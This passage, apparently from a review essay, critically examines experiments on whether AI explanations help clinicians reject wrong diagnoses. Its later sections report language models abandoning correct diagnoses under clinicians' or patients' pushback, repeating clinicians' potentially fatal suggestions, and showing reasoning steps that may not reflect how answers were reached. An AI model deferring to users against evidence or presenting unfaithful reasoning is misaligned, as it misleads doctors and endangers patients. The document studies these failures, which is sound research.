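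This result is evidence against the idea, suggested by Eiband and colleagues' placebo experiment, that any explanation reassures people equally well. The clinicians in the insulin experiment evidently paid some attention to what the explanations contained. But their score combined the accuracy of the dose with their confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less confident after reading a nonsense explanation might have scored lower. The experiment also doesn't show whether a good explanation would have helped clinicians notice a wrong dose, because the researchers didn't make the doses wrong.

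The genuine explanations could also conceal faults in the model, because experts reviewed them repeatedly and engineers then added constraints to make them fit medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down and his blood sugar had gone up. The original explanation listed this as a reason for a lower dose. The experts said it should be a reason for a higher one, so the engineers corrected the explanation method but left the model that recommended the dose unchanged. If the rise in blood sugar really had led the model to recommend a lower dose, the corrected explanation would hide a fault that the original had revealed.

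### Experiments that bear on only part of the question

Some results cited for or against explanations are weak evidence about wrong advice. In a second experiment, described in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians only correct advice. Some X-rays had marks showing where the suggested condition was visible. The marks raised accuracy by 5.66 points among physicians who weren't radiologists. Among radiologists, the rise was 3.41 points and not significant.

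Both sides of the dispute would expect this. The marks may have informed the physicians by helping them see the condition, or only persuaded them to accept advice that happened to be correct.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied decisions with no agreed right answer. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor judged 16 cases, some with no advice, some with other doctors' prescriptions, some with an AI's recommended doses, and some with those doses and a ranking of the most important factors.

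The AI's doses moved the average fluid prescription by 90 millilitres an hour, and by 85 when the doctors also saw the ranking. The shift in the vasopressor dose was the same with and without the ranking. This counts against the view that explanations always make advice more persuasive. However, the average could stay the same if the ranking made doctors follow some recommendations more closely and reject others. Several doctors commented that the factors in the rankings didn't seem physiologically plausible, so a few may have doubted the AI for that reason. There was no agreed correct dose, so nobody can say whether their doubt was justified.

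Nagendran and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on choosing psychiatric medication that did include intentionally poor recommendations. Explanations didn't help clinicians reject them, which agrees with the Michigan result on X-rays.

The newest of these experiments, *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compares explanations only with one another. In it, 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with a conversational AI that presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Each doctor judged 40 cases, in some blocks with a more reliable AI and in others with a less reliable one. The format didn't significantly affect their accuracy, but highlighted text received the highest trust ratings.

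The doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, which implies only about 31 wrong answers out of 880, or about eight per format. No format could have improved much on that, so the result is weak evidence about which would work best in harder cases. Since every doctor saw some explanation, the result also can't show whether an explanation is better than none.

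### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the Michigan and Chinese experiments may be whether the explanation of a wrong output contained a clue to the error. In Michigan, a biased rating came with a heat map that highlighted the wrong areas. In the Chinese experiment, ChatGPT-4o gave reasons for its diagnosis and could support a wrong one with facts from the case, so the reasons didn't show students why the diagnosis might be wrong.

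People's explanations can contain more helpful clues than the AI's about whether an answer is right. Khanna and colleagues cite an experiment by Graeber, Roth and Schesch in which people explained their answers to financial questions to one another. The explanations did more to spread correct answers than incorrect ones, largely because people who were right gave richer reasons. The AI's reasons were about as rich for wrong diagnoses as for right ones, so students couldn't use this clue.

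The errors also fell on different kinds of cases. The averages in the Chinese study imply that about six in ten students started with the right diagnosis when the AI was right, but only about three in ten did when it was wrong. The cases the AI got wrong were often hard for the students too, so most students had no correct diagnosis to keep. Jabbour and colleagues chose where to introduce their errors, and their participants usually did well without AI. In a hospital, some errors are likely to come from hard cases and others from faults such as the one that made the Mount Sinai model recognise an X-ray machine.

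How clinicians can use an explanation also depends on the task. In the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, heat maps helped radiologists overrule wrong outputs when the task was to find lung lesions. A radiologist can look at the coloured area and see whether it contains a lesion. The breathless woman's doctor can likewise see that the lung is whiter under the coloured patch, but not whether infection or fluid is the cause.

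That would explain why heat maps can help with one task and not another, but the experiments weren't designed to test it. They also had different participants, and specialists may be less ready than medical students to give up a correct diagnosis. A better test would give the same clinicians two tasks with the same kind of heat map, one in which they could check the output by looking at the coloured area and one in which they couldn't.

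### "No effect found" and "no effect"

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that explanations made no difference, or that the experiment was too small or too imprecise to detect a difference. Telling these apart requires checking which effects the data rule out.

In the Michigan experiment, each group made at most about 2,000 judgements with biased ratings. If these were independent, the margin of error on the 2.2-point difference would be roughly 3 points either way, so the heat maps could have made accuracy anywhere from about 1 point worse to about 5 points better. The true range is probably wider, because one clinician's judgements are likely to be related to each other. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that these heat maps restored most of the lost accuracy, but it doesn't show that they were useless.

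In the 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the estimated benefit of marks on X-rays was 5.66 points for physicians who weren't radiologists and 3.41 points for radiologists. Only the first estimate was significant, but the reported significance levels imply that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the marks help only non-radiologists. In the insulin experiment, the AI's dose reduced the average error by 0.13 units and the explanation reduced it by a further 0.12. Neither reduction was significant by itself, so the data don't support crediting the improvement to the dose alone.

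How well clinicians catch wrong advice is especially hard to study because only the cases with wrong advice count. Suppose clinicians reject 30% of wrong outputs without explanations and 40% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, researchers would need about 350 independent responses to wrong advice in each group. Khanna and colleagues had more than 500 in each, but every student gave several, so the responses were not all independent. In the insulin experiment, eight clinicians each judged ten cases with faulty explanations, giving 80 responses. Chu and colleagues had 110 responses for each format with the less reliable AI, and the AI was wrong in only some of those.

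## How expertise and timing change the effect

Khanna and colleagues found that written reasons made medical students more willing to abandon a correct diagnosis, though an experienced doctor might notice what was wrong with the same reasons. Xu and colleagues compared lay people, medical students and primary care physicians who received AI advice about skin conditions, and varied whether the advice came before or after participants made a first diagnosis.

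*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, reports that written rationales helped lay people most when the AI was right (by about 13%) and hurt them most when it was wrong (by about 21%). These figures match the December 2025 preprint, which gives the detailed results. According to the summary, physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was bad. This result is harder to interpret because the physicians were usually wrong before they saw any advice.

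### Two tasks, four displays and two orders

The 623 lay people each judged 12 photographs as showing either melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs.

The 153 physicians had a harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed up to three possible diagnoses, with the help of an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. On average, the AI was wrong on 2.5 of the 12 photographs. Another 320 participants, all medical students, did the same task.

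Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays: a prediction with only a confidence score, a heat map, similar images or a written rationale. They also assigned the order in which participants answered with and without the AI output. The human-first group answered before and after seeing the output, while the AI-first group answered with the output visible and then with it hidden.

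Xu and colleagues chose the photographs they showed physicians so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time, but on the full test set its average accuracy across the four main conditions was only 48%. They cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin, while one with 47% accuracy widened it. A clinic that installed the model as trained might therefore not see the benefits that Xu and colleagues found.

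### Lay people followed written reasons most closely

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% of the time with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

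Compared with the prediction alone, written rationales raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself. With written rationales, accuracy was 34.5 points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but only 23.2 points higher with the prediction alone. The 11.3-point difference between those gaps was significant (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). This is fairly good evidence that written rationales made lay people follow the AI more closely.

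By the break-even formula, written rationales would beat the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). The AI was right 83% of the time, so the rationales raised average accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who helped write both this study and the 2021 case against explanations, attributes the lay people's improvement to reliance on a model that happened to be very good. The improvement came almost entirely from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by 11 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

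Poor explanations could still persuade lay people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained roughly 9 to 12 points more from written rationales than from heat maps or similar images.

In one case the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by writing that "The shape of one half does not match the other half," which can also be true of a harmless mole. The prompt had instructed GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, and Xu and colleagues accept that this may have produced a confident tone. Rationales expressed with less certainty might have persuaded fewer people.

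These results concern doctors too, because patients now consult such tools before an appointment. Columbia DBMI describes patients who arrive convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis, so the doctor has to change their minds as well as find the right diagnosis. Xu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "irregular border" can change how a lay person sees an ambiguous mole. If so, the AI's explanation may already have influenced how a patient describes her own skin to the doctor.

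### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

Without AI, physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right one 16.1% of the time. The AI raised both figures considerably. The table gives the gains in percentage points, adjusted for differences between participants.

| Display | First diagnosis | Any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +25.8 | +45.0 |
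| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written rationale | +17.7 | +36.9 |

On the first diagnosis, physicians gained most from the bare prediction and least from written rationales. The difference of 8.1 points wasn't significant, and its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 in favour of written rationales. When any of the three diagnoses counted, heat maps did best. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that physicians are better off without an explanation, although Zewe reports that they performed best without one.

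When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own training and resisted the error. But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could fall by no more than 11.5 points, whereas the lay people's could have fallen by nearly 70.

Comparing proportional losses is fairer. Wrong advice with written rationales lowered lay people's accuracy by 21.1 points from roughly 70, a loss of about 30% of their correct answers. The same proportional loss would have lowered the physicians' accuracy by about 3.5 points. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups, so only about 20 saw each display after giving their own answer. Each of these groups judged about 50 wrong outputs, 2.5 per physician, and their initial answers were right in perhaps six of these cases. A 30%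 loss would have been about two correct answers per group, far too few to distinguish from chance.

The preprint's comparison of displays is too imprecise to show whether written rationales helped or harmed physicians when the AI was wrong. Physicians who saw written rationales did 2.8 points better than those who saw only the prediction, but the confidence interval runs from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better. Written rationales could have reduced physicians' accuracy in these cases by more than half, and the experiment might not have detected it.

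Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose the photograph shows Lyme disease, the physician first enters psoriasis, and the AI suggests pityriasis rosea. If she switches, she has followed bad advice, but her score is zero both times. Nearly nine in ten of the physicians' first diagnoses were wrong, so most of the deference to wrong advice, if there was any, would not have changed the accuracy score. Counting how often physicians ended up with the AI's wrong diagnosis would measure deference more directly.

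The physicians also seem to have resisted good advice. Copying the AI's diagnosis into one of the three boxes every time would have been right in about 79% of cases. With the AI's help, the physicians were right in about 60% on the same measure, so they must have left out the AI's diagnosis in at least a quarter of the cases in which it was correct. Physicians who were slow to change their minds whatever the advice would also have looked resilient to bad advice.

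### Who counts as deferential

Xu and colleagues also sorted participants by how they behaved across all 12 photographs. They called participants deferential if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. This definition fits anyone who always follows the AI, but it also fits anyone who ignores the AI and doesn't know the answers.

For the physicians, that second possibility is the likely one. A physician with an accuracy of 11.5% gets a given case wrong 88.5% of the time. If she ignores the AI entirely, the chance that she gets all 2.5 of its wrong cases wrong is

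0.885^2.5 ≈ 0.74.

About 74% of physicians who ignored the AI would have counted as deferential. Only about 9% of lay people who ignored it would have, because each had two cases that the AI got wrong and lay people got each case wrong 30.3% of the time (0.303² ≈ 0.09). The calculation assumes that the cases were independent and that those the AI got wrong were no harder than the rest. If they were harder for physicians too, the 74% would be higher.

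This weakens the comparison with medical students, which Xu and colleagues use to argue that expertise protects people. After adjustment, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 13.0. A small difference in skill could produce the whole gap. If students were right 8.4% of the time without AI, and physicians 11.5%, then 80% of students and 74% of physicians would count as deferential even if they ignored the AI. The analysis adjusted for years of experience and self-reported knowledge of skin disease, but not for accuracy without AI.

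Columbia DBMI states that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The adjusted figures are less orderly. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, the deferential share was 16 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years, but only 4 points lower among those with five to ten and 3 points lower among those with more than 20. (The tables also include an age group of "under 18" for the physicians, so at least one participant gave a false age or wasn't a physician.)

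The label also helps to explain why deferential people did worse before they saw the AI. Lay people labeled deferential started at 65.8%, against 72.5% for the others. To avoid the label, a participant had to answer correctly on at least one case the AI got wrong, and one photograph in 12 is worth 8.3 points, more than the lay gap of 6.7. Among physicians the adjusted gap was 19.4 points, which one photograph can't explain, but physicians who knew more dermatology would have avoided the label more often however they treated the AI. Xu tells Zewe that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray. That may be true, but these results would suggest it even if it weren't, because the measure labels unskilled people as deferential.

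### What still holds about expertise

The floor doesn't affect the lay results, because lay people had plenty of correct answers to lose and lost many of them. The physicians' gains from correct advice are also too large to be chance. Physicians may still be better than lay people at resisting persuasive but wrong reasons. Xu's plausible explanation is that an expert can check a reason against what she already knows, while a novice may treat the reason as evidence. But most of the physicians in this task didn't know the answer, so few had a correct diagnosis to check the AI's against.

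In Gaube's experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists rejected wrong advice more consistently than other physicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on other lesions) with the AI's prediction alone, and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The improvement was statistically significant but uneven. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

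Xu and colleagues report a benefit of written rationales for physicians that doesn't depend on the deferential label. Physicians' confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy when they had written rationales (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). The researchers suggest that physicians thought harder because they were cautious about the rationales. Each group had few physicians, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, a physician's confidence would be a better guide to when she needs a second opinion.

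### When the AI output comes first

A doctor who sees an AI's output of "pneumonia, 80%" before forming her own view may find it harder to think of heart failure, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Xu and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing how often clinicians deferred to the AI when they saw its output before forming their own view and when they saw it afterward.

Among physicians with written rationales, the share was 19 points higher when the AI came first. After adjustment the difference was 12.1 points, with a confidence interval from −4.4 to 28.6 (p = 0.150), so the data are compatible with no effect or a small one in the opposite direction. The adjusted differences were 9.9 points for heat maps, 9.0 for similar images and almost zero for the bare prediction, and none was significant. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that written rationales shown first "produced particularly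 strong deference" among physicians, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to show that order matters more for written rationales than for the other formats.

The deferential label is less of a problem when comparing the two orders. Random assignment should have made the two groups of physicians equally skilled, so those who ignored the AI would have received the label equally often in both. But the high starting rate leaves less room for an effect of order to appear.

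Averaging the four displays gives a steadier estimate. If the groups are treated as independent, showing the AI first raised the deferential share among physicians by about 8 percentage points on average (confidence interval roughly −1 to 17). Among lay people, the increase was between 7 and 10 points for every display. None of these four increases was significant separately, but their average was about 9 points (roughly 4 to 15). The evidence for an effect of order is therefore fairly good for lay people but only suggestive for physicians.

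Whether people made their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's made no clear difference to their final accuracy. Lay people who judged first were half a point more accurate than those who saw the AI's answer first. Physicians who judged first were two points less accurate, with an interval from 9.1 points less to 5.0 points more. Average accuracy is a poor measure of anchoring, though, because the AI was right in most cases and anchoring on it usually helped.

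Hiding the output afterwards had little effect. When AI-first participants reconsidered their answers without it, accuracy changed by 0.2 points for lay people and 2.3 points for physicians, and neither change was significant. Participants could remember what they had seen, so a hospital that wants a doctor's independent opinion probably has to ask for it before she sees the output.

### A photograph without a patient

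Participants saw only a photograph, without the patient's age or medical history, and couldn't ask questions. A physician who suspects Lyme disease would normally ask about tick bites and how fast the rash had spread. For pityriasis rosea, she would ask whether a single patch had appeared first, and for atopic dermatitis, whether the skin had itched since childhood. Not having these answers may be one reason the physicians were right so rarely. It also removed much of the advantage of experience, since experienced doctors know which questions to ask.

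The experiment therefore tested only the effect of seeing the AI's output before or after making a diagnosis. In a clinic, a doctor can also see the output before or after hearing the patient's account. The breathless woman's doctor might see the classifier's output first and never ask how she sleeps, or might first hear that she sleeps propped up on pillows and then wonder why the classifier predicted pneumonia.

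## Written reasons from language models

The breathless woman's doctor may wonder why the classifier predicted pneumonia but has no way to ask it. Suppose the hospital also has a language model with access to the patient's notes and the classifier's result. The doctor types her question and gets the reply that a raised white cell count, low oxygen and whitening at the base of the right lung together fit pneumonia.

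A language model's written explanation uses the patient's own details, and the doctor can reply to it. If the doctor points out that the patient sleeps propped up on pillows, which counts against pneumonia, the model might write that people with pneumonia often breathe more easily sitting up. That is true of many lung conditions, so the doctor may accept it. A heat map can't explain away evidence against the diagnosis in this way.

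*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether such fluency makes clinicians follow wrong advice more often, though it calls this plausible. The experiments with medical students and with photographs of skin come close, since both compared written reasons with an answer alone, but participants could not ask the AI anything in either experiment.

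### Why the displayed steps may not be the real ones

Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces text one small piece at a time and calculates each piece from all the text before it, including its own. Writing out steps therefore lets it do more computation before answering, which often improves the answer.

The reasoning steps a model writes can affect its answer without fully explaining it, because the prompt also influences the answer directly. For example, a nurse's "?pneumonia" at the top of the notes could make the model more likely to answer pneumonia, even if the steps mentioned only the blood test and the X-ray. The unmentioned hints in the experiments on faithfulness influenced answers in the same way.

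The doctor may not see the model's chain of thought. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that many products hide it and show a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing".

Lack and colleagues argue against showing users such reasons at all. They think text that resembles human reasoning makes a system look like something one could defer to, and that users do defer when they also believe it knows more than they do. People wouldn't ask just any human to calculate a drug dose, for example. In a study they cite, an explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't", letting the AI's reasons replace their own weighing of the evidence.

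Lack and colleagues argue that asking models for user-facing reasons "should be actively discouraged", but they did not test this on clinicians. Their best point is that even a faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer might persuade people to accept it. They also claim the evidence shows that explanations make people more likely to follow wrong advice, though the experiment in which heat maps helped radiologists overrule wrong outputs is an exception.

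A written reason can also be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, because a doctor can still check what it says about the patient. If the model writes that the patient has a fever and the chart shows a normal temperature, the doctor has found a mistake, even though she can't tell whether the supposed fever affected the model's answer.

### ChatGPT with deliberate errors

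Early research on language models in diagnosis suggested that doctors were making too little use of them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored over 15 points higher than the physicians without access.

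Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, tested the opposite risk. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in language models' capabilities, prompt writing and critical evaluation of the output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

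The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning. According to the public registration of *Trust or Verify?*, physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The table gives the results from the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

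| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger still. Each physician gave six of the 264 answers, but the intervals are about as wide as they would be if all the answers were independent, so they may be too narrow.

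The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but some of it may reflect the lack of helpful advice. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis on her own might get it right with correct advice and still miss it with flawed advice. Her score would be lower with flawed advice, even though that advice didn't cause her mistake. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't separate these two effects. It also can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had received it. It does show that 20 hours of training isn't enough to make wrong advice harmless. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests another remedy.

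The trial compared good advice with bad but did not vary whether the advice came with reasons. Wrong advice can do great damage even without reasons, as it did in Gaube's first X-ray experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that they believed an AI had suggested. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

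### Short reasons and long ones

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, comes close to isolating the effect of written reasons. In the trial, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with a justification for each.

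Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for wrong answers don't support this. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasons followed 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. Those shown the short answer followed 30.6% when the accompanying explanation was also wrong, and 25.0% when it was right.

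The improvement must have come mainly from something else. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasons, but in 15 when it asked only for a diagnosis. One extra correct answer could raise a radiologist's average accuracy by up to five percentage points. Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often when they came with step-by-step reasons. These reasons still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Step-by-step reasons may therefore help radiologists accept correct advice, but this trial provides little evidence that they help radiologists reject incorrect advice.

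The short answer averaged 63 words, against 189 for the step-by-step version, and the published example of it includes reasons, so the trial compared brief reasons with longer ones. In the same example, the step-by-step version names the diagnosis in its first sentence and gives the reasons afterwards. Since a language model writes in order, the later sentences can't have helped to produce the diagnosis. They justify it, although the paper calls them a chain of thought.

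Ranked lists seemed to mislead radiologists the most. Radiologists followed between 63% and 80% of the wrong diagnoses at the top of a list, perhaps because a list of five diagnoses looks complete. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with this format and in only four or five with the others, so the formats were not compared on the same set of cases. The breathless woman's doctor might still benefit from a list that put heart failure second, if the doctor read past the first diagnosis.

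### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A language model can also cite sources, which gives the doctor something outside the model to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to the sources it finds. They asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. For each question, the physicians then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

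In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the system in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it.

These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the support at random, so a physician who had begun to doubt her own answer might have been readier to see support for the other answer. Physicians also had good reason to be swayed by sources, because the system was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters saw support, compared with 65.8% where they didn't.

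Based on the paper's counts, the physicians would have been right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%) if they had always adopted the system's answer, compared with the 82.6% they achieved. Citations made them more likely to accept some wrong answers, but overall they deferred to the system too little.

An accurate citation can still leave the diagnosis uncertain. A guideline might confirm that pneumonia often whitens the base of a lung and raises the white cell count. The breathless woman's doctor could follow the link and find that the model had quoted the guideline correctly, yet be no closer to knowing whether this patient has pneumonia.

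### When the doctor and the model make the same mistake

An AI can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, but it can also do harm by agreeing with a wrong one, such as a mistaken suspicion of pneumonia. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI second opinion*, call this false confirmation and say that such errors seem exceedingly difficult to detect. A disagreement would at least give the doctor a reason to look again. In his doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) contrasts false confirmation with two errors that begin with a disagreement, in which a doctor either rejects correct advice or accepts incorrect advice.

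The usual measures of reliance miss false confirmation because they count only cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first. The counts from Chanda and colleagues imply that the physician and the AI were both wrong in 44 cases, though not always with the same answer. The physicians never reached the right answer in those cases. The experiment didn't test whether some would have corrected themselves on a second look without the AI.

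The value of agreement between a doctor and an AI depends on whether their opinions are independent. Suppose each correctly diagnoses 80 of the same 100 patients, and there are only two possible diagnoses. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68 patients and are right about 64 of those, or 94%. If 15 of the AI's 20 errors are on patients the doctor also gets wrong, they agree on 90 patients and are right about 75, or 83%. That is only slightly better than the 80% the doctor gets right by herself.

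A language model that reads a doctor's notes is unlikely to give an opinion independent of hers. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. Without the clinician's reasoning, the model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 65.8% of runs. This rose to 93.5% when the researchers gave the model the clinician's reasoning and told it to carry out its own analysis.

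Repeating the clinician's suggestions helped when the clinician was right. But when the researchers left the correct diagnosis off the clinician's list, the models also listed it less often, by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Expert raters judged that some of the clinician's proposed next steps could lead to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these in at least one of 20 runs, and one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

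If the breathless woman's doctor writes "likely pneumonia" in the notes and then asks the model for an opinion, it may return the same diagnosis with better reasons. The doctor probably hasn't thought of all those reasons, so they look like new evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how this could happen but don't measure how much an explanation adds to the effect.

*AI and XAI second opinion* recounts a long-running disagreement about whether AI should give second opinions at all. Kempt and Nagel would allow it unless the AI's conclusion differs significantly from the first doctor's, in which case another person would be brought in. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether the AI agrees or not. Kempt and Nagel's rule doesn't protect against false confirmation, where the AI agrees with a doctor who is wrong. Jongsma and Sand's rule is safer but would save little of a second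 doctor's time.

### Is arguing with a model a real contest?

The doctor can also object, for example by typing, "The patient has slept propped up for weeks. Isn't this heart failure?" If the model then changes its diagnosis, the doctor may feel that she has tested the output and corrected it. But her objection tested the output only if the model would have kept its diagnosis had she been wrong.

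Lopez and colleagues measured this by presenting the models with scripted arguments. They argued for the correct diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the model had been right. The last column of the table adds a calculation of how likely the doctor's objection is to be right once the model has switched, assuming that the objection was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand.

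| Model | Switched after a correct objection | Switched after a wrong objection | Chance the objection was right if the model switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 80% |

GPT-4o's agreement is almost no evidence that a clinician's diagnosis is right, because the model switched to that diagnosis 78.5% of the time even when no expert would have considered it. A switch by the reasoning versions of GPT-5 is more informative, but they kept a wrong diagnosis about three times in four after being given a good argument against it. A doctor who gave up at that point would have accepted a wrong diagnosis because the model persisted.

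When clinicians objected wrongly, giving reasons had no consistent effect on how often the models switched their diagnosis. GPT-5 without reasoning switched more often when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong diagnosis (45.7% of cases) than when the clinician merely asserted it (16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often after reasons (42.9%) than after a bare assertion (73.9%). A doctor can't know which pattern to expect unless someone has tested the model she is using. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

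*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which covers 1.2 million trials, and *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) measure only whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure from the user, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. The second paper also counts a failure if the model gives a wrong diagnosis after any of several challenges, so longer conversations produce more failures. A model with a 10% chance of abandoning a correct answer in each round would fail in 41% of five-round conversations.

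Patients can also lead models to a wrong diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) uses a simulated patient whose beliefs about what is wrong vary in plausibility. In one example, the patient believes they have an invented disease called Vorliera syndrome, and within one turn the model replaces a correct leading diagnosis with it.

A model should respond differently when the breathless woman says she thinks she has heart failure than when she says she wakes at night unable to breathe. Her opinion about the diagnosis may be mistaken, but her account of her nights is evidence that the model may not have had. To check whether that evidence matters, a doctor could start a new conversation, enter the facts about her nights without naming any diagnosis, and see what the model lists. If heart failure now comes first, her opinion can't be the reason.

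Even then, only the text on the screen has changed. If the woman argued with a chatbot at home and its answer changed to heart failure, she would still be taking antibiotics until someone who could change the prescription heard her objection.

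## How explanations change the course of clinical reasoning

Two doctors could both diagnose the breathless woman with pneumonia, one after reading "pneumonia, 80%" and stopping there, the other after seriously considering heart failure. An experiment that records only final answers doesn't capture this difference, so some researchers have asked clinicians to think aloud, tracked their eye movements, or logged how they used the software.

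### Thinking aloud about sepsis

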